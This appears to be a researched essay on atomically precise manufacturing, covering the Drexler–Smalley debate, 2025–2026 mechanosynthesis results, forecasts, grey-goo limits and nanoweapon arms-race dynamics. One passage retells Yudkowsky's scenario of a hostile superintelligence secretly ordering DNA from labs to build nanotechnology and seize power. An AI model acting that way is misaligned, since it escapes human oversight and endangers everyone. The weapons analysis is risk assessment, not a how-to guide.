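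A nanofactory should be fast because its parts are small. At a tip speed of one metre a second, a metre-long arm covers its own length once a second, while an arm a millionth as long does so a million times. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimated that each device could carry out more than a million operations a second, and that a complete system could assemble a kilogram of product in under three hours. The system could double its own capacity about as quickly, so ten doublings would take little more than a day and turn one factory into more than a thousand.

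Drexler's two books make different claims. *Engines of Creation* described tiny mobile "assemblers" that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy that atomically precise manufacturing (APM) does not include a machine that can make every possible object, and he considers the evidence for factories stronger than the evidence for mobile assemblers. Much of the criticism of his work was about the assemblers.

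### Drexler's argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules. Smalley attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001, and Drexler answered with open letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the last round of their dispute, two letters from each man.

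*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) explains Smalley's original objections, known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". The first is that a chemical reaction involves about ten atoms in a space too small to fit a separate manipulator for each one. The second is that the atoms would stay stuck to the manipulator. Drexler replied that his machines neither had nor needed such fingers. The atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine that holds the molecule controls them all. Enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, do precise chemistry without fingers.

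Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but objected that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that water destroys. Biology produces wood and bone but has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Smalley also asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would find and correct its mistakes.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, living cells or water. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as random motion does in a liquid, and keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions. He regarded errors and broken parts as engineering problems that computer control and spare components could handle.

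Smalley's best argument, made in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but most of the time it will be the wrong one. He wrote that the atoms have to move relative to one another in a particular way, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler had said that if the wrong product appears, the designer can change the conditions or choose a different target. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing reason to think the list of reactions that worked reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list".

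The letters ended there. Smalley never showed that mechanosynthesis was impossible, and the manipulator "fingers" he objected to were not part of Drexler's design. But Drexler could not point to enough tested reactions to build a machine. Experiments could settle whether such a set of reactions exists, but hardly any had been done by 2003.

### The National Research Council's verdict in 2006

Congress asked the US National Research Council to review federal nanotechnology research, and the council's report devoted four pages to APM. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but found them hard to evaluate because almost no one had demonstrated the underlying ideas in a laboratory. It concluded that the range of possible reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this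 time", and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

Drexler's proposal has no known flaw, but a factory could obey every law of physics and still be too slow, or make too many mistakes, to be worth building.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it spent only two pages on the subject and seems to have had the assemblers of *Engines of Creation* in mind.

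The scientists Open Philanthropy interviewed for its review generally thought some form of APM was plausible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. None of the interviewees thought the exchange between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter.

### Moving atoms one at a time

The main tool for this research is the scanning probe microscope, which moves a very fine tip over a surface and can detect individual atoms or push them around. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms were only resting on the metal. In 2003 a Japanese team came closer to Drexler's idea by using mechanical force alone to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back.

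Diamond, the material the Nanofactory Collaboration most wanted to use, proved much harder to work with. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) reports in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that Moriarty's team gave up on it after ten months. Apparently only one group anywhere had imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface, and without an image nobody can tell whether an experiment has worked. Moriarty's team moved to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch.

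The latest progress comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company. A scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces the company back to Nanofactory Corporation, which he joined in 2008. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) demonstrates CBN's method by removing hydrogen atoms. The flat end of the microscope's probe serves as the building site, and tall molecules on the surface below act as tools, which reverses the usual arrangement.

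Each tool is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top. The researchers press the probe against the tool until the carbon bonds to the silicon, then pull the probe away. The carbon either stays on the silicon or remains attached to the tool, sometimes pulling a silicon atom off with it.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. They first covered the silicon with hydrogen, which made it unreactive, then removed hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. Success rates for the four kinds of placement they counted ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. Their largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also attached a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms.

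In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54 per cent). They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, and the team used it to cut an L shape by removing about ten atoms.

These results bear on Smalley's last objection. He was nearly right about bare silicon, where pressing the molecules together gave the intended reaction only about half the time. Preparing the surface raised the success rate to between 84 and 97 per cent, and redesigning the tool for a different reaction raised it to 100 per cent, which is the kind of adjustment Drexler had in mind. But so far only a few reactions are reliable, all of them on one type of silicon surface, in a vacuum, at about −196°C or colder.

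The evidence also comes from a single company that has filed patents on the work and keeps most of its data private. The researchers identified what they had built by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. Cowie and colleagues give several other reasons for their interpretation, but the evidence would be much stronger if an independent laboratory repeated the results.

### The distance to a factory

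An error rate of a few per cent is good for a first demonstration but far too high for a factory, because the risk of failure accumulates over many steps. The most complicated sequence that Cowie and colleagues measured had four steps, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about a 70 per cent chance of completing the eight-atom structure without a mistake. If every step had a 97 per cent success rate, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake would be about 5 per cent.

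Rintamaki says that a robot arm Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms and that the design is not well understood. Building it two atoms at a time would take 2 million steps. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about one in 3 million steps. Correcting errors along the way would allow a much higher rate. Blue and colleagues made a start on error correction when one of their tools knocked a silicon atom out of place and they removed it with another tool.

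Speed is a bigger obstacle. Cowie and colleagues did not report how long each placement took, but they took a new image after each small step of the approach, so one placement a minute is probably optimistic. At that rate, building Drexler's arm would take nearly four years, and placing a kilogram of carbon would take nearly 50 billion billion years.

Drexler's answer is to use vast numbers of much faster machines. If each placed a million atoms a second, about 5 million billion devices could assemble a kilogram of carbon in under three hours. If each device had 4 million atoms, like Drexler's arm, together they would weigh less than half a gram. This arithmetic is why the idea attracts serious people, but it doesn't show how to make the first device.

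Rintamaki lists five milestones: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. Researchers have reached the first and, with the four-atom chain, may have taken the earliest steps towards the second, but nobody has built a motor by mechanosynthesis.

### A softer route through DNA and proteins

Some researchers would rather start with biological molecules, which assemble themselves. In DNA origami, short pieces of DNA fold a long strand into a planned shape. The method has produced boxes, gears and rotors. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024), a typical flat structure made this way has about 200 points where chemists can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are therefore 6 or 7 nanometres apart, around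 40 times the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

Proteins offer finer control. Ribosomes build them by joining amino acids in an exact order, at up to about 20 a second in bacteria. Chemists can now design proteins not found in nature. In 2022, a group led by David Baker at the University of Washington reported an axle and ring made from such proteins that assembled themselves, but the parts turned at random because nothing drove them in one direction.

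| System | What it puts in place | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's microscope, 1990 | Xenon atoms resting on metal | 35 atoms |
| Cowie and colleagues, 2026 | Carbon pairs bonded to silicon | 18 atoms |
| DNA origami | Molecules attached to folded DNA | About 200 points on each piece, and a trillion copies at once |
| Ribosome in a bacterium | Amino acids in a chain | Up to about 20 a second |
| *Nanosystems* proposal | Reactive molecules | Over a million operations a second for each device |

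Microscopes can place atoms precisely, but only one or two at a time. Self-assembly produces enormous numbers of copies, but the products are soft and most have to stay in water. A nanofactory would have to place atoms as precisely as a microscope does and make as many copies as self-assembly does.

### Backward chaining from the factory to the protein

Drexler's plan for building a nanofactory uses backward chaining, starting from the goal and working back to something people can already do. A finished nanofactory could build another. Engineers would need a simpler machine that could handle stiff materials to build the first one, and a still simpler machine to build that. The chain ends with proteins and DNA, which laboratories can already make to order.

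Open Philanthropy describes an early link in this chain, a kind of 3D printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules and work in liquid. It could position its working end to within about a nanometre. *Nanosystems* calls for about a tenth of a nanometre, which the printer could not achieve because heat would make its soft parts jiggle too much. Drexler would use such printers to build stiffer machines, and use those to build still stiffer ones.

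The doubtful step is going from soft machines in water to hard machines in a vacuum. Richard Jones, a physicist who thinks the biological route is the more promising start, told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would do this, although he could not rule it out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, turned the chain into a story about a hostile superintelligence. In an older version, quoted by one of titotal's readers, the AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which send back proteins that combine into an artificial ribosome. The ribosome makes a second generation of machines, which makes a third, which makes diamond-like nanotechnology. Yudkowsky later called the result "diamondoid bacteria". He presents the story as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so he expects a real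 one to find something better.

The claim that AI could design bioweapons and nanoweapons at about the same time depends on this chain. AI has made great progress on the first link, and AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins well. But knowing a protein's shape is still far from designing one that works as a machine, and the later links do not involve proteins.

### titotal's reply

titotal found that the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to have begun with a tweet by Yudkowsky in 2021 and does not appear in the scientific literature. The serious research behind it is the work on diamond mechanosynthesis, which titotal considered "fairly dead" by 2023.

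titotal goes through one of the Nanofactory Collaboration's theoretical papers to show how many difficulties arise in a single step. The researchers simulated a tool that would put a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Two such tools would fuse if their tips met, and a tool that touched its neighbour's side would pull off hydrogen and become useless. In the simulation, the version with germanium failed to leave its carbon behind in four trials out of five. A later paper by the same group claimed that it would work every time, which titotal doubts.

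Proteins might not help with any of this. titotal asks why a tool would work better when held by a wobbly biological machine than by a precise, computer-controlled microscope. Two tools that stick together because of their chemistry will do so whatever is holding them.

titotal also doubts that AI could avoid years of experiments. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly for anything but very small systems, so simulations use approximations, and good ones can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Laboratories also have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. titotal estimates that molecular nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever arrives.

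Experiments in 2026 have made part of this out of date. titotal wrote that placing a single carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard, but CBN Nano Technologies has now done it hundreds of times, although on silicon instead of diamond. The work had also never fully stopped, since at least one company had continued it in private. titotal's wider point holds, because the company is still on the early steps.

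Several readers objected that titotal had answered a different question. A forecast for human researchers is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do, and titotal's discussion of AI covers only the next decade or so and assumes no sudden explosion in AI's abilities. Others argued that Yudkowsky's case never depended on diamond, which was only an example. Another reader replied that if someone repeats an example for years and it turns out not to work, people should become at least slightly less confident in the conclusion. That seems fair, and it weakens the claim that nanotechnology is an easy route to power, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence could find another route.

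### Which missing steps need a laboratory

Much of the remaining work is intellectual, such as inventing tools for many more reactions, finding an assembly order in which no step blocks a later one, and designing a factory with conveyors, motors and fault detection. Drexler did some of this alone in the 1980s with very limited computers. A capable AI could do far more and check millions of designs, more than any person would have time to consider.

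Other steps depend on facts nobody has measured. The 2025 paper on inverted microscopy lists the problems its method had to solve, such as making atomically clean probes, lining up molecules with atomic precision and working out what had reacted. These are mostly problems of laboratory technique. A factory would raise others, including how quickly molecular bearings wear out and how often a machine makes mistakes after a billion operations. Researchers can simulate a bearing, but they would have to build one to check the simulation.

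The carbon experiments give a small example of how theory can mislead. A simple calculation suggests that the carbon should come away with the tool, because it bonds very slightly more strongly to the tool than to the silicon. In practice it nearly always stayed on the silicon, and a fuller simulation of the whole movement reproduced this result. A designer relying on the simple calculation might have rejected a tool that works.

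This suggests tests that could decide between Yudkowsky and titotal. If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems should become able to predict the results of new mechanosynthesis experiments, and each new reaction should take fewer trials than the last. If titotal is right, even very capable systems will keep needing long series of experiments to get each reaction working.

The early part of the chain would gain support if someone built a machine from designed proteins that repeatedly placed small molecules where its designers wanted. The most important evidence would be a soft machine that built a stiff, working part from a material other than protein, which nobody has reported. If many well-funded, AI-assisted attempts failed at that step, the whole route would look much less likely.

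### Forecasts and what they forecast

Predictions by supporters of APM have a poor record. In 1986 Drexler expected molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have mass assembly working by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030, but it never received the money it wanted. In 2015 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given heavy investment and agreement on how to develop it. Neither condition was met, so this forecast has not really been tested.

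The most careful recent estimate comes from Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* reports that he gave advanced nanotechnology a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible and a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. He stressed that these figures were unstable guesses.

Snodin's definition is broader than Drexler's in that it includes any nanoscale machinery with similar manufacturing ability, whether or not it looks like a nanofactory. It is also less demanding. The system would have to make complex, high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and produce its own weight in products every three days, while *Nanosystems* describes a system about 26 times faster.

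| Forecast | What would exist | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Molecular assemblers | By about 2016 | None stated |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial nanofactories | By 2030 | Enough funding |
| Drexler and Phoenix, 2015 | APM able to change society or pose serious risks | Possibly within a decade | Heavy investment and an agreed approach |
| Snodin, 2022 | Advanced nanotechnology | 4–5% chance by 2040 | None |
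| titotal, 2023 | Molecular nanotechnology | At least 60 years, if ever | Research continues at its current rate |

Most of Snodin's probability depends on AI. He put the chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI at only 1 to 2 per cent. For the case where transformative AI comes first, he multiplied a 16 per cent chance of such AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the technology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that AI would then develop it before 2040:

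0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03.

Many people would now put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 much higher. If it is 80 per cent, the same calculation gives 16 per cent. If that AI arrived in the early 2030s, the 40 per cent should probably rise too, because more years would be left for development.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that advanced AI is more likely to develop as a large collection of specialised services than as a single agent with its own goals. If so, governments and companies could have excellent tools for designing molecular machines without any AI system having goals that would lead it to use them. They would still have to run the experiments, and the 40 per cent in Snodin's calculation is largely a guess about how quickly AI could help them finish that work.

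## What could nanoweapons do?

If atomically precise manufacturing (APM) works, states could build ordinary weapons in enormous numbers within days, and small groups might get weapons that only states have now. Either change could make a catastrophic war more likely or more destructive. Machines that copy themselves by consuming living things could in principle kill everyone, but they are very unlikely to arise by accident, and the heat they gave off would probably slow them down.

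### Grey goo and the arithmetic of doubling

The best-known fear about APM is of a machine that turns plants and animals into copies of itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, say the physicist Freeman Dyson was perhaps one of the first scientists to raise the problem, in a 1972 lecture. Drexler made it famous as "grey goo" in *Engines of Creation*, where he warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

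Repeated doubling explains why he thought in days. A machine the size of a bacterium weighs about 10^-15 kilograms. If it and all its copies keep copying themselves, their total mass after 100 doublings is

10^-15 × 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^15 kilograms.

All life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10^15 kilograms, according to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). If self-replicating machines doubled every 100 minutes, 100 doublings would take just under a week. Most of the growth would come at the end. After five days the machines would weigh only about 5,000 tonnes, as much as a small warship.

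Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how much physical limits would slow this process, which he called global ecophagy, or eating the ecosystem. He estimated that the smallest machine able to live off natural biomass would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. If copying time were the only limit, such machines would consume the biosphere in about two hours.

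The machines would first have to spread across the Earth. At average wind speed, this would take about a month from a single starting point, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced points. Distance would therefore give some protection against a laboratory accident but very little against a planned attack.

They would also need the right chemical elements. Living matter is about 23 per cent carbon, so a kilogram of machines made mostly of carbon would use up several kilograms of biomass. Sulphur is scarcer, and the designs that Freitas examined contain so much of it that the shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could probably make machines that need less.

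### Waste heat and warning time

Heat is a tighter limit on the machines' growth. Freitas assumes that they would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. At full speed, they would boil or burn the biomass they feed on. To keep the average warming of the Earth's surface to about 4°C, they would have to take around 20 months to consume the world's biomass. With 19°C of warming, heat would start to slow their growth when they made up only 0.001 per cent of that biomass, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

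The 20-month estimate may be too long. It assumes 5 × 10^23 joules of waste heat, but Freitas also calculates that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10^23 joules. Machines powered only by biomass could not release more heat than that. With the same 4°C of warming, they could consume the biosphere in about four months, although they might not have enough energy to do so.

More efficient machines would weaken the limit much further. Drexler has argued that a refined process might waste only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. By Freitas's figures, the final doubling could then take about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency. Plants, after evolving for a very long time, use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they capture.

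Freitas treats about 4°C of warming as the level that climate monitoring would detect at once, but satellites could spot local hot areas much sooner, so he recommends constant infrared surveillance of the whole Earth. A slower replicator could avoid being detected by its heat, but it would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass every year just to outpace regrowth, so people would have years to notice the damage. Detection would help only if somebody had already prepared a way to destroy the machines.

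Of the machines in Freitas's paper, the one that would give the least warning floats in the air, takes carbon from carbon dioxide and runs on sunlight. It would be very hard to build because it would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. If such machines were already spread around the world, they could go from blocking 1 per cent of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. At that point they would weigh about 370 million tonnes, more than twice as much as the soot from the largest nuclear war in Xia and colleagues' study. Their growth would then slow because they would be shading one another.

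Freitas proposes a fleet of defensive robots that would drag a very fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. A few dark days would not cause a famine. Without such a fleet, the darkness could last for years, because the machines blocking the sunlight are so small that they sink very slowly, and they could replace any that rain washed out.

### Why factories would not need to forage

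Useful manufacturing does not require anything that could live in the wild, as Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarised the paper's message in *You have been 'grey gooed'*: molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not copy themselves. He complained that the fear of runaway machines had drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition.

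A machine that lived off the biosphere would have to find food, digest many different materials, power itself, carry its own instructions and survive the weather. A factory can get purified chemicals from a tank, electricity from the grid and instructions from a computer, so its owner would gain nothing by making it able to feed on plants.

Production can grow exponentially even when the machines rely on outside inputs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces that assemble more arms, so their number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and control signals, and growth stops if the operator cuts off any of these.

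Freitas agrees that replicators able to consume the biosphere are very unlikely to arise purely by accident, except in experiments that try to evolve general-purpose artificial life. He called for an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves, but would allow software simulations to continue.

### Replicators built as weapons

The remaining possibility is that someone builds such machines deliberately. An attacker would only need to destroy the parts of the biosphere that people need, or kill people directly, rather than convert the whole biosphere into machines. Freitas expects that the machines in such an attack would first multiply as quietly as possible, then stop copying themselves and do their damage.

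He thinks defenders would have the advantage during the first stage. They could stockpile defensive machines beforehand, those machines would not need to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complex machine is easier than building one. Of these advantages, only advance preparation would remain fully effective in the second stage.

Catching an attack early would require extensive monitoring. Freitas calculates that checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10^21 microscopic robots. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, the output of around ten large power stations. But people would have to accept these robots inside their bodies and trust whoever controlled them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that effective countermeasures should be feasible with significant effort, and notes that the computer scientist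 Bill Joy objected to the idea of a "nanoshield". He worried that a worldwide defence system might itself go wrong and attack living things.

An ordinary military would have little use for a replicator that killed indiscriminately. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, discussed a self-copying "genocide germ" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from about 1997. He thought it was possible but dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy whose armed forces no longer depended on people.

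Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, set grey goo aside as too unlikely to matter much. They argue that few people want to destroy all life and that those who do are unlikely to have the technical ability. The second point depends on grey goo remaining difficult to make. If an AI system could do most of the work for anyone who asked, safety would depend on few people having the motive and on restricting access to the machinery.

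### Two rivals and one doubling time

Someone could use APM to mass-produce ordinary weapons without wanting to kill everyone. Open Philanthropy expects APM to make weapons cheap and quick to produce in large numbers from an extremely small manufacturing base. These weapons could include drones, guided missiles, aircraft, and the launchers and vehicles that carry nuclear warheads.

Gubrud argues that this would make peace between equally matched rivals unstable. An arms race is unstable if a country that builds slightly faster can gain a real advantage before its rival matches the increase. Gubrud thinks self-copying production would allow this, because each generation of machines that a country misses puts it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces.

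Suppose that two countries have identical factories, which double their capacity every T hours, and that one starts h hours before the other. While both are still growing, the leader's advantage is

leader's forces ÷ follower's forces = 2^(h/T).

The ratio depends on how long the head start is compared with the doubling time. In the table, 15 minutes is the fastest time that Gubrud suggests for mature systems, three hours is close to Drexler's estimate for a nanofactory, and three days is the slowest that meets Snodin's definition of advanced nanotechnology.

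| Head start | Doubling every 15 minutes | Doubling every 3 hours | Doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | Almost equal |
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 1 day | Resources run out first | 256 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 week | Resources run out first | Resources run out first | 5 to 1 |

The danger depends heavily on which estimate of the doubling time is right, and this can't yet be measured because nobody has built a nanofactory. If the doubling time were 15 minutes, a government that spent an hour confirming an intelligence report would be outnumbered 16 to 1, but if it were three days, the government could spend a day deciding and fall only slightly behind.

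The lead would also be temporary. Once the first country had used up its materials or energy, its forces would stop growing, and a rival with equal resources would catch up after a delay equal to the head start. This would give the leader a reason to attack quickly. Gubrud thinks a weaker country might start building in secret and then, once discovered, feel it had to use its advantage before losing it.

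Limited energy supplies would probably end the doubling early. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, all the electricity the United States generates in a day would be enough to make roughly 400,000 tonnes of goods. That is about four times the weight of a large aircraft carrier, or enough for 400 million one-kilogram drones. Once production used all of that electricity, it could grow only as fast as the country added power supplies. Gubrud accepts that early systems would be slower and need special facilities and feedstocks, but he expects later ones to draw materials directly from their surroundings and build whatever facilities they need.

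People might also slow things down, because they have to design the weapons, test them and decide how to use them. Gubrud thinks advanced AI could remove this limit. He also thinks AI that automated a whole military economy could create similar instability even without APM, although its factories would copy themselves more slowly.

### What a rapid build-up would do to deterrence

Rivals could fill the seas and near-Earth space with small armed machines and sensors. Gubrud expects missile submarines to become impossible to hide once there are enough sensors. Opposing machines would be so close together that one side could launch a surprise attack everywhere at once and destroy much of the other side's force before it responded. Adding more machines would shorten the distances between them and increase the advantage of striking first.

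Insect-sized machines might secretly enter another country and disable its nuclear weapons. Governments have usually tolerated spying in peacetime, but a country that found thousands of these devices near its missiles could not tell whether they were there to spy or to attack. It might decide that this was its last chance to retaliate.

APM could also produce large numbers of interceptors and dig deep shelters for whole populations, perhaps within days. Shelters save lives in a war, but may also persuade leaders that they could survive one. Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike depends on very cheap interceptors, which APM might supply. But APM would also make missiles and decoys cheaper, so the attacker would not necessarily gain an advantage.

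Gubrud doubts that any country will get far enough ahead to disarm the others. He expects several countries to acquire the technology at about the same time, and thinks nuclear weapons will remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology is very refined. He still expects an arms race, because each country will fear that a rival might get that far ahead.

Umbrello and Baum think this fear may be overstated. By their count, only 10 of the world's 200 or so countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two have run an open-ended nuclear arms race. They add that most states prefer accurate, low-yield weapons and that routine military upgrades rarely cause wars. But so few countries have nuclear weapons partly because they are expensive and difficult to make. APM would remove much of that restraint, which weakens the historical comparison. Still, Umbrello and Baum are right that being able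 to build something quickly does not force a government to build it.

### Wider access to nuclear and other weapons

Aird and Aldred worry that APM could put nuclear weapons within reach of many more countries, and possibly of groups or even individuals, while making it much harder to monitor who had them. A group that could make one bomb might also be able to make many. They compare this to Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, which asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to build. They describe these points as tentative.

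APM rearranges atoms but cannot turn one element into another, so anyone using it to build a nuclear weapon would still have to obtain uranium or plutonium. Cheaper and smaller industrial equipment could make this easier, but nobody has shown by how much.

Existing nuclear powers could expand their arsenals much further. *Nanotechnology and International Security* says that states have made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945 and that the United States could produce hundreds of thousands more with ordinary technology if it had to. With APM, Gubrud finds an arsenal of millions "easy to imagine". But he does not say where the fissile material would come from, and that many warheads would need many times as much as states have used so far. Aird and Aldred point out that the expectation of APM could also unsettle rivals before anyone had built it.

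80,000 Hours warns that widespread access to atomically precise manufacturing (APM) could let individuals make things as destructive as nuclear weapons or catastrophic pandemics, and that cheap prototypes could speed up weapons design. APM may add fairly little to the danger from pandemics, because biological weapons already copy themselves without it. Umbrello and Baum expect APM to make arsenals smaller and easier to hide, though better sensors could help governments find them.

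### Which of these could kill everyone?

A self-copying weapon is the strongest candidate for causing human extinction directly. It could keep spreading as long as it had food or sunlight, so living on a remote island would offer less protection than in a nuclear war. Extinction would still require a design that worked in almost every environment, defences that failed almost everywhere, and a builder willing to risk dying too.

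Several million one-megaton warheads might also do it, because their destructive blasts could cover all the land on Earth, but only if somebody chose to aim them at the whole world.

Drones and conventional missiles kill the people they are aimed at, and enough of them could kill billions. They would probably contribute to human extinction mainly by starting a war between nuclear powers or making leaders afraid of losing their deterrent. A small group with a few nuclear bombs could not reach everyone, but it would also be a risk factor because it could destroy cities and perhaps start a larger war.

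Humanity could also survive but permanently lose its freedom. According to Umbrello and Baum, Bostrom has suggested that APM could help a hostile group form an oppressive world government and keep it in power with cheap surveillance devices. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this is unlikely as long as enough other people have APM and can resist.

### Setting the benefits against the harms

Umbrello and Baum, writing for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to judge whether APM would be good for society overall. They weighed its effects in six sectors, plus a seventh category for any others, without quantifying them.

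| Sector | Main benefits | Main harms | Umbrello and Baum's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Cheap goods and medicine | Unemployment, greater inequality | Modest benefit |
| Environment | Cheap solar power, removal of carbon dioxide | Easier mining and deforestation | Very large benefit |
| Military | Precise weapons could replace nuclear ones | Powerful weapons for rogue states and terrorists | Tentatively a benefit |
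| Surveillance | Finding terrorists, exposing abuses by officials | Political oppression | Unclear |
| Artificial intelligence | Monitoring dangerous projects | Faster computers leave less time to make AI safe | Harm, possibly large |
| Space travel | Cheaper and lighter spacecraft | None discussed | Large benefit, but less urgent |

The military judgement is based on the argument that nuclear powers might give up their warheads if accurate conventional weapons could deter attacks just as well. APM could make those weapons cheap, and a war without nuclear warheads would carry no risk of nuclear winter. But Umbrello and Baum concede that the conventional weapons would be easier to use. If Gubrud's argument is right, a threatened country might keep more nuclear weapons rather than disarm.

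They tentatively conclude that APM would do more good than harm, mainly because climate change is a well-established danger and the other dangers are more speculative. They add that larger risks from terrorists or AI could reverse this conclusion. Solar power has become much cheaper since 2018 without APM, so the environmental benefit of APM is probably smaller than it seemed then. Their overall judgement also provides little information about human survival, because large benefits to health and the environment could outweigh a small chance of extinction without reducing it.

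It also matters whether APM or transformative AI arrives first. Umbrello and Baum's main worry about AI is that APM would provide much faster computers while people were still learning to make AI safe. Snodin, however, thinks APM is more likely to arrive by 2040 if transformative AI comes first. If AI did come first, APM could not hasten its arrival, but the first governments to use APM would already have AI that could design weapons and run the factories.

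## What could weapons in space do to people on Earth?

A large asteroid steered into Earth is the only space weapon that could kill most of humanity directly, and an attacker would probably need years of visible work to redirect one. Metal rods dropped from orbit would do roughly as much damage as large conventional bombs, and a nuclear warhead is no more powerful in orbit than on a missile. The most immediate danger is a nuclear explosion among satellites. It would kill few people at first, but it could blind a country's early-warning system, making nuclear war more likely.

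### How much energy the weapons carry

The energy of a moving object is

E = ½mv²,

where m is its mass and v its speed. Objects in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, travel at about 7.8 kilometres a second. Each kilogram therefore carries about 30 megajoules, seven times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Asteroids typically hit the Earth at about 20 kilometres a second, which gives them between six and seven times as much energy per kilogram as a satellite. Their enormous mass makes a much bigger difference.

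| Weapon | Energy, as an amount of TNT |
|---|---|
| 100-kilogram rod in low orbit | 0.7 tonnes |
| Ten-tonne rod in low orbit | 73 tonnes |
| Ten-megawatt laser firing for a whole day | About 200 tonnes |
| Large nuclear warhead | 1 megaton (a million tonnes) |
| Asteroid 100 metres wide | 65 megatons |
| Asteroid 1 kilometre wide | 65,000 megatons |
| Asteroid 10 kilometres wide | 65 million megatons |

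The asteroid figures assume a speed of 20 kilometres a second and rock that weighs 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre.

### Rods dropped from orbit

Kinetic bombardment means hitting the ground with a solid object that moves so fast it needs no explosive. Jerry Pournelle, later a science-fiction writer, thought of the best-known version while working at Boeing in the 1950s. Satellites would drop telephone-pole-sized tungsten rods, now nicknamed "rods from God".

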